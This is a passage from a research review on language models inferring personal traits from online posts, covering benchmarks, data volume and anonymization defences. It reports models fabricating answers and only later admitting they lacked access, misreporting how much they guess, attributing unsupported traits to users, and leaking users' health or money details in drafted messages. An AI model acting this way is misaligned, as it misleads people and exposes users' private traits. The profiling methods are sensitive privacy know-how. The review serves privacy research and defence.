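The profiles came from Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits. Staab and colleagues sampled 520 users and 5,814 of their comments, written between 2012 and early 2016. They kept only comments from 381 subreddits where people were likely to reveal a trait, including many devoted to a city or a US state.

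Two of the researchers read the profiles and recorded what they could infer about eight traits. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for their certainty and for how hard it was to infer. They could see which subreddit a comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases, while the models got only the comments and their dates. The researchers produced 1,184 labels and tested the models on the 1,066 they were at least "quite certain" of.

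| Trait | Labels tested | Form of the answer | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 2 options | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | free text | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 4 options | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | free text | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | within 5 years | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | free text | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 6 options | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 5 options | 62.5% |

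GPT-4's first guess was correct for 85.5% of all labels, and one of its three guesses was correct for 95.2%. Sex, the easiest trait to infer, makes up more than a quarter of the labels, so first-guess accuracy would fall to 81% if every trait counted equally. Smaller models did worse. Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 66% with 70 billion.

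GPT-4 found some clues easier than the human readers did. On five of the traits, including age and location, it was right 77.9% of the time at hardness level 3 and 84.2% at level 4. At level 4, the readers often had to look something up, such as a local drink, but the reasoning was simple, and a model with a lot of stored knowledge can skip the search. At level 5, GPT-4 was right 69% of the time, but that level had only 13 labels.

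The two researchers spent 112 hours labelling the profiles. GPT-4 labelled the same profiles in 27.5 minutes, roughly 240 times faster, for about 20 dollars. At an assumed wage of 20 dollars an hour, the human work would have cost about 2,250 dollars, roughly 100 times as much. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the researchers also had to rate their certainty and write the answer key. Even so, someone who could once afford to profile a handful of people can now profile thousands. The models seldom refused the task. Anthropic's Claude models refused 2.8% of requests and Google's PaLM 2 models refused 10.7%.

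### Who is missing from the 85.5%

With 520 profiles and eight traits, there were 4,160 possible labels. The readers could fill in only 26% of them with reasonable certainty, and the accuracy figures cover only those. Someone who profiles a new group of users wants an answer for everyone. For age, GPT-4 was right for 94 of the 120 users with a usable label, or 78%. If it also guessed the ages of the other 400 and got, say, 40% of them right, its accuracy over all 520 would be 49%. Nobody knows the real figure for those 400, because the readers couldn't work out their ages.

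The same problem affects other tests, such as Davoudi and colleagues' test of whether models could infer occupations and interests from tweets. They used 383 verified accounts with more than 500 followers, a filled-in profile description and at least 200 original tweets in three years. They chose such accounts to get reliable labels, and acknowledged that this could skew the data towards public-facing accounts. Two researchers labelled each user from the description and the tweets. A score on these users can't be applied to someone with 30 tweets and an empty profile.

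The Reddit labels also record perceived traits, since the users never confirmed them. Staab and colleagues had a second reader label about a quarter of the data. The two readers agreed on 222 of 246 labels, and only seven of the disagreements were serious, such as "single" against "in a relationship". GPT-4 scored 92.7% on the 222 agreed labels, so some of its apparent errors probably came from doubtful labels. But readers can agree and still be wrong, as when most players in the Dutch guessing game took a 16-year-old boy for a girl. If GPT-4 makes the same mistake as the readers, its answer is scored as correct.

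The comments had been public for years, so they might have been in the models' training data. To check, the researchers gave the models the beginning of each of the 720 longest comments and asked for the next 50 tokens (words or parts of words). The models reproduced a few famous jokes, web addresses and the like, but nothing particular to these users. Word-for-word memory is therefore unlikely to explain the scores, although a model could still have absorbed facts about a user without the exact wording. Davoudi and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting tweets from January 2024 onwards, after their models' training had ended. GPT-4's F1 was 0.85 on these and 0.845 on average on the older tweets, so it doesn't seem to have relied on memory. However, they ran this test only for authorship, not for traits.

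### Compared with trained classifiers

The most direct comparison uses PAN's 2018 competition, where Daneshvar's winning classifier scored 82.2% on gender in English. Staab and colleagues did not have access to the official test set, so they gave GPT-4 the tweets of 1,900 users sampled from the competition's training set. With no examples to learn from, GPT-4 got the gender of 1,715 right, or 90%. The two scores come from different users, but the eight-point difference is large compared with the 1.2 points that separated the top three teams in 2018.

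In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), classifiers trained for each trait beat a small language model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, on every trait and in every kind of text. *The Shrinking Landscape* also warns that language models may have been trained on its datasets, because other researchers had already published them. The same is true of PAN's 2018 tweets, and Staab and colleagues ran their memory check only on the Reddit comments. If GPT-4 had been trained on the tweets together with their labels, its 90% would be too high.

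GPT-4 also guessed traits well without seeing any posts. Staab and colleagues used US census records for 1,000 New York residents born abroad and had the model guess one trait from several others, such as a person's sex from their job, income and working hours. GPT-4 nearly matched XGBoost, a standard method for tables of data, on sex, income and place of birth, although they had trained XGBoost on about 100,000 records. So the model has learned which traits tend to go together. When a post contains few clues, it can use this knowledge to make a plausible guess, but the guess will tend to be wrong for people who are unusual for their group, such as a male nurse or a pensioner at university.

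### Artificial users and what they miss

Staab and colleagues did not release the Reddit profiles used in their test, so other researchers couldn't repeat it or use it to compare new models. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) presents a replacement called SynthPAI, in which both the people and their comments are artificial.

The researchers had GPT-4 invent 300 profiles with the same eight traits, plus a description of how each person would write. Language-model agents played these people in 103 simulated Reddit threads, producing 7,823 comments. Each agent received a profile and the conversation so far, with instructions to write comments that strongly reflected the profile without stating the traits outright. GPT-4 suggested which traits a reader could infer from each comment, and people checked its suggestions. In a separate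 experiment, people asked to tell these comments from real ones did barely better than chance. The researchers also tested 18 language models on the data and came to the same conclusions as on real Reddit profiles.

Anyone can use SynthPAI, but its synthetic users have written fewer and much shorter posts than real Reddit users, according to *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025). This probably makes their traits harder to infer.

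Other differences make the test easier. Yukhymenko and colleagues kept a label only if it matched the profile behind the comments. If an agent playing a 60-year-old woman wrote something that made the human checker think of a young man, the researchers dropped the label. Real users sometimes write like someone else, and a test without such cases can't measure how often such writing fools a model.

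The agents' writing also reflects GPT-4's stereotypes of how, for example, a 60-year-old woman or a Zurich banker writes. A model that shares those stereotypes has an advantage here that it may not have with real people. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this problem in *SocialMaze*, where a model must infer a user's age group and gender from product reviews written by language models. They say the test measures whether the model shares stereotypes with the models that wrote the reviews, and they don't treat the scores as evidence about real populations.

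### Newer models on artificial and real users

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, tested newer models on synthetic comments (SynthPAI) and on a new set of real Reddit comments, which they collected and labelled by Staab and colleagues' method. They were developing a tool that rewrites posts to prevent inference and needed to know how well models did on the original text. The table shows how often the first guess was correct.

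| Model | SynthPAI | Real Reddit users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.1% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 54.5% | 61.4% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 44.6% | 62.9% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 44.9% | 44.3% |

Most models did better on the real users, probably because real people sometimes state a trait outright, while SynthPAI's agents were told not to. The models rank in a similar order in both columns, so SynthPAI seems more useful for comparing models than for estimating how accurate a model will be in practice.

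The real-user scores are imprecise. All are multiples of 1/70, which suggests that the set has only about 70 labels. GPT-4o's 78.6% would then be 55 correct answers out of 70, and its true accuracy could plausibly be between 68% and 87%. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro would be only four answers. GPT-4's 85.5% in 2023 isn't directly comparable with either score, because it came from different users and labellers.

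### Models that look up the account

In all these tests the researchers chose the text. A model that can browse the web can find the text itself, and may also find a name and a photograph. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave three such models only X usernames and asked for each user's age group, gender, socioeconomic status and politics. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, and a browsing version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

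The researchers first created 48 artificial accounts and had GPT-4o write 30 tweets for each. X suspended 21 of the accounts, leaving 27. All three models could read posts, profile descriptions and pictures, and none refused the request. The models also guessed the traits of the suspended accounts, where only a name and a picture were still visible. Their guesses about gender and politics were about as accurate as for the working accounts, so they can't have needed the tweets. The researchers concluded that the models relied mainly on users' names to infer gender. There were too few accounts for any of these comparisons to be conclusive, but they suggest that such guesses may not be evidence about a person's writing. A user with a false persona will usually have chosen a matching name and picture.

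The researchers then tested GPT-4o and o3 on 1,384 real users who had reported their own traits in a 2018 survey. Neither model was better overall. GPT-4o scored higher on politics and socioeconomic status, o3 scored higher on age, and they scored about the same on gender, where both scored highest. Every score was above 50% except o3's on politics. The researchers consider this well above chance because three of the four traits had three or four categories.

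The majority baseline is a fairer comparison than chance, however, because the categories were far from equal in size. One age group ran from 25 to 64. The median age in the survey was 33, and few users are likely to have been over 64, so always answering "25 to 64" would probably be right for well over half of them. For status and politics, the researchers had merged the three middle answers of a five-point scale, so "middle class" and "moderate" probably cover most users too.

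The models made more errors on some groups than on others. The browsing Llama model labelled none of the artificial accounts as female and recognised none of the conservative ones. Among the survey users, GPT-4o was significantly worse at identifying the politics of conservatives than of liberals or moderates, and o3 identified men's gender more reliably than women's. On the other traits, the two models showed no significant differences between men and women. Using GPT-4o to estimate the number of conservatives in a group would therefore give a skewed count, even if its overall accuracy looked acceptable.

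### Clues that an assistant adds

People increasingly let AI assistants write messages for them, and an assistant may have information about its user that the user would never have mentioned. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a reader could infer from such messages. They gave each assistant the stored memories of an invented person, including three records that pointed to one sensitive trait, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. The assistant then answered a routine request, such as one about a hotel booking or company dinner. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read only the reply and offered up to three guesses about the sender's private traits.

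An assistant might ask a hotel for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast without mentioning diabetes. The researchers counted a guess as a leak only if the assistant could have completed the task without revealing the trait. They also ran every task with the sensitive records removed and subtracted the rate at which GPT-5.6-Luna still named the trait. This excludes lucky guesses and guesses based on the rest of the person's background. The Reddit accuracy figures include both.

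The table shows results for assistants instructed not to overshare. Each assistant wrote five replies per task, and the researchers counted a leak if any reply revealed the trait.

| Assistant | Reply named the trait | First guess correct | One of three guesses correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% | 16.3% |
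| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% | 37.4% |

Without the privacy instructions, the first guess was correct in 16.6% (Gemini) to 59.7% (Muse Spark) of cases. Raising GPT-6.1-Sol's reasoning effort from low to high reduced how often it named the trait from 18.1% to 4.9%. With indirect clues, the reduction was much smaller, and the rate for first guesses fell from 42.2% to 35.4%. Once the assistant had the privacy instructions, deleting the name of the condition from the stored records made almost no difference (20.6% compared with 21.0%), because the model could work out the condition from details such as insulin supplies.

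These rates are for the worst of five replies, so the risk from a single message is lower. A different guesser might also pick up more or fewer clues than GPT-5.6-Luna. The study covers messages about travel, meals and meetings, but an assistant could also reveal clues when it drafts a social media post from what it knows about its user. Users can't be relied on to catch the clues before sending. Wang and Feamster (2026), in *Beyond PII*, found that 240 Americans were only a little better than chance at judging what a model could infer from a text.

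### Guesses without evidence

The prompt that Staab and colleagues used, which Yan and colleagues adapted, tells the model to give three guesses for each trait. For sex, the only options are "male" and "female". In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, a model inferred that the writer of a comment about James Bond films was a man, mainly because he called himself a "bloke". After software rewrote the comment to remove such clues, the model answered "female", citing the writer's expressive tone. The correct answer would have been "unknown", because the rewritten comment no longer indicated the writer's sex.

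Alizadeh and colleagues saw a more extreme case with a model from the company Mistral. It answered their questions about X users, mostly wrongly, and replied that it had no access to the accounts only when they asked for an explanation.

*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measured how often models make unsupported claims about a user. Given three facts about a person, 12 models wrote personalised text containing claims that the facts didn't support. These claims were most common for the traits that are hardest to observe. In a small follow-up with longer conversations, nine of the models kept attributing new traits to the user at a steady rate of roughly 5 to 15 per round. An analyst who feeds a model's earlier conclusions back into it could easily end up with a detailed profile based on very little evidence.

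Asking the model how much it guessed may not help. In the same study, models that reported less unsupported inference tended to do more of it, as assessed by a separate judge model (correlation −0.60). With only 12 models, this estimate is very uncertain (confidence interval −0.90 to +0.06). It does fit Lee's finding that most models' stated confidence in matching exam answers to ages did not indicate whether the matches were correct. Anyone who wants a system to answer "unknown" at the right moments therefore has to set the abstention threshold by testing the system on users whose traits are known.

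## How accuracy depends on the amount of text

Accuracy depends heavily on the amount of text, so an abstention threshold tested on users with 200 posts may not suit a user with two. Studies describe the amount of text in three ways that are easy to confuse: the length of one post, the number of posts per user, and the amount of labelled text used to train the classifier. A classifier trained on three million tweets may still have only 22 tweets from each user it classifies.

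### Post length, post count and training data

In *Discriminating Gender on Twitter*, Burger, Henderson and colleagues varied both the training data and the number of tweets per user. They followed links from Twitter accounts to blogs whose owners had selected a gender, which gave them 146,925 training users with 3.3 million tweets. The classifier identified gender correctly for 66.5% of users from one randomly chosen tweet each, and for 74.5% from all of their tweets, 22 on average. Always answering "female" would have been correct for 54.3%.

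Extra training users mattered less at this scale. Doubling their number raised accuracy from 91.1% to 92.0% for a version of the classifier that also used names and profile descriptions. Cutting the training data lowered the Netlog classifier's accuracy more, but that classifier started with far fewer posts and the cuts were deeper.

Published gender scores based on the user's own text rise steadily with the amount of text. The last row comes from a study by Bamman and colleagues. Peersman, Edwards and colleagues (2022) report it in *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* as the best Twitter result they found.

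| Text from each user | Gender correct | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One tweet | 66.5% | Burger and colleagues |
| All tweets, 22 on average | 74.5% | Burger and colleagues |
| 100 tweets | 82.2% | PAN 2018, English |
| More than 600 tweets | 88.0% | Bamman and colleagues |

Only the first two rows come from the same users, so different labels and better classifiers may explain some of the rise in accuracy in later rows.

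Accuracy improves less and less as text is added. In *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, going from 100 to 1,000 comments per Reddit user raised personality prediction scores by up to five points, and further comments added almost nothing. In *Foundational Study on Authorship Attribution of Japanese Web Reviews for Actor Analysis* (2026), where software had to identify who wrote a review, each extra review per person also helped less than the one before. The reviews were hard to tell apart because half of them had fewer than about 60 characters and many contained stock phrases.

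An often-repeated figure for very short texts, the 72.1% accuracy on gender in blogs that Zhang and Zhang reported in 2010, is doubtful. Peersman and colleagues, in the Netlog paper, describe the test material as 10,000 segments of 15 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Rangel, Rosso and colleagues (2014), in *Overview of the 2nd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2014*, repeat this and contrast it with the 80% or more that others reached on texts of at least 250 words. But the 2022 survey by Peersman and colleagues describes the same study as using 3,226 blogs of about 400 words each. Both descriptions could be true if Zhang and Zhang cut the blogs into pieces. Even so, 72.1% would be surprisingly good for 15 tokens when a single tweet gave 66.5%, so I wouldn't rely on it.

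### Joining posts or pooling predictions

An analyst with 25 posts from one user can join them into one document and classify it once, or classify each post separately and combine the 25 predictions, for example by majority vote.

Joining a user's posts into one text lets a model combine weak clues from different posts. A mention of trams in one post and a local derby in another might together identify the user's town, even if neither does alone. Pooling separate predictions for each post loses such combinations, but it shows which posts conflict with the overall prediction, which can matter if two people share an account or a user slips out of a persona.

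The arithmetic of voting looks very encouraging at first. Suppose the classifier judges each post correctly 60% of the time and its errors are independent. The vote is right if at least 13 of the 25 answers are right, and the probability of that is

P = Σ C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25−k), summed from k = 13 to 25, which is about 0.85

With 101 posts it would be 98%. In practice, however, errors on the same user's posts tend to go together. If the correlation between any two errors is *r*, then *n* posts are worth only about as much as this number of independent ones:

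effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, so it is only approximate for a vote. For 25 posts with a correlation of 0.1, it gives 25/3.4, or about 7 independent posts. A vote over 7 independent posts is right 71% of the time.

| Posts | Vote correct, independent errors | Effective number, r = 0.1 | Vote correct, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 3.6 | 66% |
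| 25 | 85% | 7.4 | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 9.2 | 73% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 9.9 | 74% |

The effective number of posts never exceeds 1/r, which is 10 for the correlation of 0.1 here. Even with a thousand posts, the vote is wrong about a quarter of the time at that correlation.

Errors on posts by the same person tend to be correlated for two main reasons. First, people post in bursts. Ten posts about the same match repeat one clue ten times, and replies in one thread share a subject and an audience. An analyst can reduce this problem by sampling posts from different months and topics. Second, some people consistently write unlike most of their group, and no sampling method solves that. Most players took the 16-year-old Dutch boy for a girl, and reading more of his tweets would only have made them surer of the wrong answer.

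The Twitter results suggest that the correlation can be well above 0.1. If a classifier is right about single tweets 66.5% of the time and its errors are independent, a vote over 21 tweets should be right about 94% of the time. The classifier that read all the tweets was right 74.5% of the time, about what a vote over three independent tweets would give. This comparison is rough because Burger and colleagues joined the tweets instead of voting, and a few very prolific users (one had nearly 4,000 tweets) raised the average number of tweets above what a typical user had.

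Running a model again on the same text adds even less evidence. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked Claude Fable 5.2 five times to name the Reddit account behind each comment in a set. It was wrong all five times for 63% of the comments and right all five times for 25%, so a vote over the five runs could have changed the result for only about one in eight.

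### The AMoC comparison

*Automatic User Profiling in Darknet Markets* (Peersman, Edwards and colleagues, 2022), part of the AMoC project on cyber offenders, tested both ways of combining posts on the same users. The researchers wanted to profile people on underground marketplaces, who might be hiding or faking their traits. They suspected that a writer's own style would show in a few posts, and that joining all the posts would obscure it.

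Nobody knew the marketplace users' true traits, so the researchers trained and tested on English data from the PAN competitions. They kept users with at least 15 posts. Posts averaged 11.1 tokens, and users averaged 97 posts. For the pooled method, they trained a classifier for single posts on half of the users, then ran it on another 30% to train a second classifier that combined the answers for each person's posts into one decision. They tested on the remaining 20%. The joined method used the same 20% for testing and the other 80% for training.

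| Trait | Single post | Pooled predictions | Joined posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63.8% | 86.7% | 68.3% |
| Age, four groups | 59.8% | 76.7% | 73.3% |

The researchers concluded that pooling is better, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. All four user-level scores are multiples of 1/60, so the test set probably had 60 users, which would make the lead on age only two users.

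On gender, the pooled method leads the joined method by 11 people, or 18 points, if the joined method's reported accuracy of 68.3% is correct. But the paper also gives the joined method F1 scores of 74.6% for women and 79.2% for men, which are impossible at that accuracy and fit one of about 77%. At 77%, the lead would be about 10 points. The pooled score may also be partly luck, since the pooled method reached only 73.2% in cross-validation on the 30% of users that trained the second classifier.

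Results on other sites were mixed. On the book site Goodreads, pooling got 72.3% of genders right and joining 62.0%. On Pornhub, joining was more accurate, at 65.0% against 49.7% for pooling. Pornhub users averaged nine messages each, compared with 26 on Goodreads and 97 in the data used to train the pooling step, which may have made pooling less accurate. About three quarters of the Pornhub users were men, so always answering "male" would have been more accurate than either method. For age, both methods fell to 25–29% accuracy on both sites, about the same as random guessing.

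Peersman and colleagues then ran the better model for each trait on 2.5 million posts by more than 150,000 users of 35 underground communities. The models labelled 58.9% of the users as 18 to 24 and suggested that more women took part than earlier surveys had found. The users averaged about 17 posts each, and the analysis included even those with only one. The researchers warned that they had no true ages or genders to check the results against. Given how the age model performed on Goodreads and Pornhub, I don't think the age figure is evidence about these communities at all.

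### Why one post can outweigh hundreds

A majority vote gives every post the same weight, although most posts contain no clue to the trait. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested giving more weight to a model's most confident answers. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, classify users as Republicans or Democrats and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The users were 3,511 members of a debating site who had stated their party and 1,992 Reddit users who were active and popular in a Republican or Democratic forum.

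On Reddit, the researchers used up to 100 recent comments per user. They joined each user's comments from the same forum into one text, which gave about 23 texts per user, then pooled the answers across forums. They left out the two party forums.

For texts on subjects other than politics, the F1 for a single text was 0.606, where guessing gives 0.5. Combining each user's answers, weighted by confidence, raised it to 0.772, and using only each user's highest-confidence texts raised it to 0.799. The same method raised F1 from 0.619 to 0.685 on the debating site while using about 30% of the texts. Both groups of Reddit users were committed enough to post in party forums, and people with milder views would probably be harder to classify.

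The likelihood ratios used earlier for single words also explain why a few texts can be enough to infer a user's profile. Suppose that one teenager in 20, but only one adult in 2,000, writes something like "got my year 10 mocks next week" (year 10 is the school year for 14- and 15-year-olds in England). The likelihood ratio is 100. If one user in ten is a teenager, this post raises the odds that its writer is a teenager from 1:9 to 100:9, a probability of 92%. Another 300 posts about the weather, football and lunch, which teenagers and adults write equally often, each have a ratio of 1 and leave the probability at 92%. A majority vote across the posts would instead give the exam post only one vote in 301.

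A language model can use such a sentence even if no user in the labelled data wrote one. Its accuracy therefore depends on whether the text contains such a sentence, and a user who has written 40 words may be easier to profile than one who has written 4,000.

Short but informative text helped older classifiers too. In the Twitter study, a user's full name alone gave the right gender 89.1% of the time, compared with 75.5% for all their tweets on the same development data. Similarly, Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2, when given published peer reviews, correctly named 80% of the reviewers who had cited their own work and 17% of the others.

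More text still helps when there is no such giveaway. In the same study, the model identified who wrote 4 of 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of 30 stories over 4,000 words. Naming a person is much harder than guessing an age group, but in both tasks more text gives a reader more chances to find something distinctive.

A single sentence can mislead. The writer may be joking, quoting a friend or talking about their own child. The sentence may also be old, since someone who was 15 in a 2019 post is about 22 now. The ratio of 100 also assumes that adults rarely write such things, which is not true of adults who pose as teenagers. An analyst can check how much the result depends on one post by removing it and running the model again. If the answer changes, the profile is only as reliable as that post.

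### Users with hardly any posts

Accuracy in naming a person also depends on how much of their writing the model saw in training. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 how familiar it was with each Reddit username. It named the author correctly in all five runs for 93% of the 96 comments by the 39 users it rated most familiar, but for only one of the 281 comments by users it rated completely unfamiliar. A new account with three posts therefore runs little risk of being named from style alone, but its owner's traits can still be inferred. For example, a model can infer that someone lives in Melbourne from a remark about a hook turn, without any earlier posts by that person.

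When a user has written little or nothing, researchers have tried inferring the user's traits from posts by people connected to them. Hamza, Jafar and Sharjeel (2025), in *Celebrity Profiling on Short Urdu Text using Twitter Followers' Feed*, collected at least 20 tweets from each of ten followers per celebrity, for 100 celebrities, and trained classifiers to predict the celebrities' traits from these tweets. They assumed that followers share a celebrity's interests, so people who tweet about cricket are likely to follow a cricketer.

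Accuracy for occupation was 40%, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four choices. Scores were 0.65 for gender and 0.45 for both age and fame. Fame had only two values, high and low, so random guessing would have done about as well. According to Hamza and colleagues, an earlier study of 2,380 English-language celebrities also had its best results for groups with a clear subject, such as sport, and age was very difficult to predict.

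Hamza and colleagues don't think the method works for ordinary users, because their followers need not share an interest with them. I would add that an ordinary user's contacts are often friends, who may well be close in age and live nearby, but relying on their posts can mislead too. The Dutch boy's friends were mostly girls, and their tweets would have supported the wrong answer. For police work, Peersman and colleagues argue in their survey that an investigator can't combine evidence with outside material that the suspect did not write, such as encyclopedia entries or search results. Followers' posts seem open to the same objection.

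### When the answer should be "unknown"

A system should return "unknown" when the text barely changes the analyst's starting odds. In the political study by Lee and colleagues, this was true of the texts for which GPT-4o gave its lowest confidence, where F1 was around 0.5, compared with above 0.8 for the texts with the highest confidence.

Withholding low-confidence answers can make the remaining ones much more accurate. On the recent public texts that Desai and colleagues collected, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author 27% of the time. It gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. For every 100 texts, a system that kept only these answers would give 25 names, about 22 of them right, and withhold about 5 right names and 70 wrong ones.

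Stated confidence was useful in both of these studies but mostly not in Lee's exam-answer test, perhaps because Lee chose answers that ran against stereotype. A model is likely to be confident and wrong about users who write unlike their group, and an average over thousands of ordinary users hides these errors. The confidence threshold therefore needs to be tested separately for each trait and model, on users with about as many posts as the ones in question. A developer could measure accuracy separately for users with 1, 5, 25 and 100 posts and have the system answer only where accuracy is high enough for the purpose.

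"Unknown" is also the right answer when a user is unlike any the developer has tested, whatever probability the model gives. This applies to most of the marketplace users in the AMoC study, who wrote on a different kind of site and often wrote less than the test users. It also applies when clues conflict and nothing in the text resolves the conflict, such as when one post mentions a year 10 exam and another a mortgage. Each trait needs a separate decision, since a user's only post may name their town but give no hint of their age.

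## Testing against users who hide their traits

Ways of hiding a trait range from leaving out the name of a town to running every post through a language model. The table shows four methods applied to the invented post about the early shift.

| Method | The post afterwards | Clues that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Cant believe im on earlies again tmrw, 6am on the ward. Missed the last tram so my daughter's stopping at her nan's. Least its derby day sunday lol" | All of them |
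| Leaving out facts | "Cant believe im on earlies again tmrw. Least its derby day sunday lol" | Slang, spelling, shift work, football |
| Changing style by hand | "I can't believe I'm working early again tomorrow, 6 a.m. on the ward. I missed the last tram, so my daughter is staying with her grandmother. At least it's derby day on Sunday." | Hospital, tram, daughter, football |
| Replacing words automatically | "Cant believe im on mornings again tmrw, 6am on the ward. Missed the final tram so my girl's staying at her gran's. Least its derby day sunday lol" | The same facts, and most of the spelling |
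| Rewriting with a language model | "Another early start tomorrow, and travel problems tonight changed my family's plans. At least there's sport on Sunday." | Early starts, a family, an interest in sport |

The last version gives away the least, but the writer's friends also learn much less from it. A test of concealment therefore needs to measure both how often a profiler still infers the trait and how much of the meaning remains.

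### Hiding an identity and hiding a trait

Adversarial stylometry means altering a text so that an analysis of its style gives the wrong answer. Most early work aimed to protect writers' identities. According to *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation* (Zhai, Rusert and colleagues, 2022), Brennan and colleagues showed in 2012 that people who disguised their writing by hand made authorship attribution much less accurate. Anonymouth, a program from the same period, identified a writer's most revealing words for the writer to change.

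*Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023) uses a real dispute in which the games company Machine Zone tried to make the review site Glassdoor reveal who had written an anonymous review. Wang asked what would have happened if the company had analysed the writing instead. Using 17 other authors as stand-ins for the staff, with about 6,500 words from each, Wang trained a support vector machine on function words and tested it on one text it hadn't seen. It ranked the true author first with a probability of 0.18, compared with 0.06 for guessing. Wang then had software translate the text into German and back, and the true author fell to third place. The example illustrates the method, but the first match was weak and a single text is too little to measure accuracy.

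The translation changed few words and kept the subject, Google's market share, so a profiler that relies on subject matter would have lost almost no information. A writer can hide their identity just by writing differently from their own earlier texts. A 40-year-old man can do that by writing like another 40-year-old man, and software could still infer his age and gender correctly. To hide his age, he has to write differently from 40-year-olds in general. A method's success at hiding authorship is therefore weak evidence that it hides traits.

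*Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (Gröndahl and Asokan, 2019) surveyed methods for disguising a writer. It concluded that manual disguise was too slow and difficult for most people, and that no automatic method available at the time reliably disguised a writer while preserving the meaning.

### Replacing words automatically

Reddy and Knight tried to hide writers' gender with a program that replaced words in Twitter and Yelp posts so that a classifier would assign the writer to a chosen gender. The program used only limited information about the classifier.

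*Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing* (Gröndahl and Asokan, 2019) presents a more elaborate program, ParChoice. It produces many versions of a sentence by swapping synonyms, turning active sentences into passive ones, removing commas and adding common misspellings. It then keeps the version that a classifier scores as most like the other group's writing.

The test of ParChoice used 10,000 sentences from Yelp reviews and three gender classifiers. Two were neural networks that read the words (an LSTM and a CNN), and the third counted features of style such as word length and punctuation. The table shows how often each classifier was right, depending on which one ParChoice had used to choose its words.

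| Classifier tested | Original sentences | Helped by the same classifier | Helped by the LSTM | Helped by a stand-in trained on other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 83% | 39% | 39% | 47% |
| CNN | 82% | 33% | 42% | 46% |
| Style features | 75% | 27% | 53% | 60% |

Changes chosen to fool the LSTM worked nearly as well against the CNN, but much less well against the classifier that counted style features. The last column shows the most realistic case, because users seldom know what software a profiler will run. Even in that case, the two networks did slightly worse than a coin toss.

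On the task of telling teenagers from adults, the stand-in version lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 62% to 40%. It also lowered the style classifier's accuracy from 59% to 50%, but that classifier was already too inaccurate to reveal much about users' ages.

The alterations often changed the meaning of the sentences. Gröndahl and Asokan judged only 54 of 100 altered review sentences to be acceptable paraphrases. Typical errors were replacing "man" with "mankind" and "issue" with "number". Twenty readers gave the altered sentences an average of 2.7 out of 5 for similarity of meaning to the originals.

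Changes to longer documents were more fragile. Mutant-X, a program that replaces words until a given classifier fails, fooled that classifier on 60% of documents in a test with five authors. Gröndahl and Asokan then retrained the same kind of classifier on the same data. Because training is partly random, the new classifier differed slightly, and Mutant-X's altered documents fooled it only 17% of the time. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021) describes the same weakness in other programs that depend on access to the profiler's classifier.

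*Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild* (2021) reports better transfer for author profiling. Its word replacements, chosen without access to the target classifier or its training data, pushed that classifier's performance below chance. They may have transferred better than Mutant-X because they hid vocabulary typical of a whole group, which any classifier trained on similar text would use, while Mutant-X exploited the quirks of one classifier.

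### One model guesses and another edits

Word replacement works less well against a language model, which can draw the same conclusion from different words. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, found that paraphrasing a text while keeping its content lowered a model's accuracy at inferring eight traits only from 65.0% to 61.4%.

Newer tools therefore use a language model to find the clues. According to *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025), the prevailing approach is a loop devised by Staab and colleagues:

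1. One model acts as the profiler. It guesses a trait and explains which parts of the text led to the guess.
2. Another model receives the text, the guess and the explanation, and makes the clues more general. In the instructions that Yan and colleagues adapted, "my husband and I" may become "my partner and I" but not "my wife and I", because the editor must not invent anything.
3. The profiler guesses again from the edited text, and the loop repeats until the profiler is unsure, the text stops changing or the loop reaches a set number of rounds.

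*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) adds an audit to each round. A model compares the guesses made before and after the edit, then lists the traits the text still reveals and the exact words that reveal them.

Shen and colleagues compared this loop with simpler methods on Reddit-style questions and answers. The masking tool, a commercial Microsoft Azure service, removes explicit identifiers such as names and places. Except in the last row, the figures show how often the model inferred the trait correctly.

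| | Original | Masking | Paraphrase | Guess-and-edit loop |
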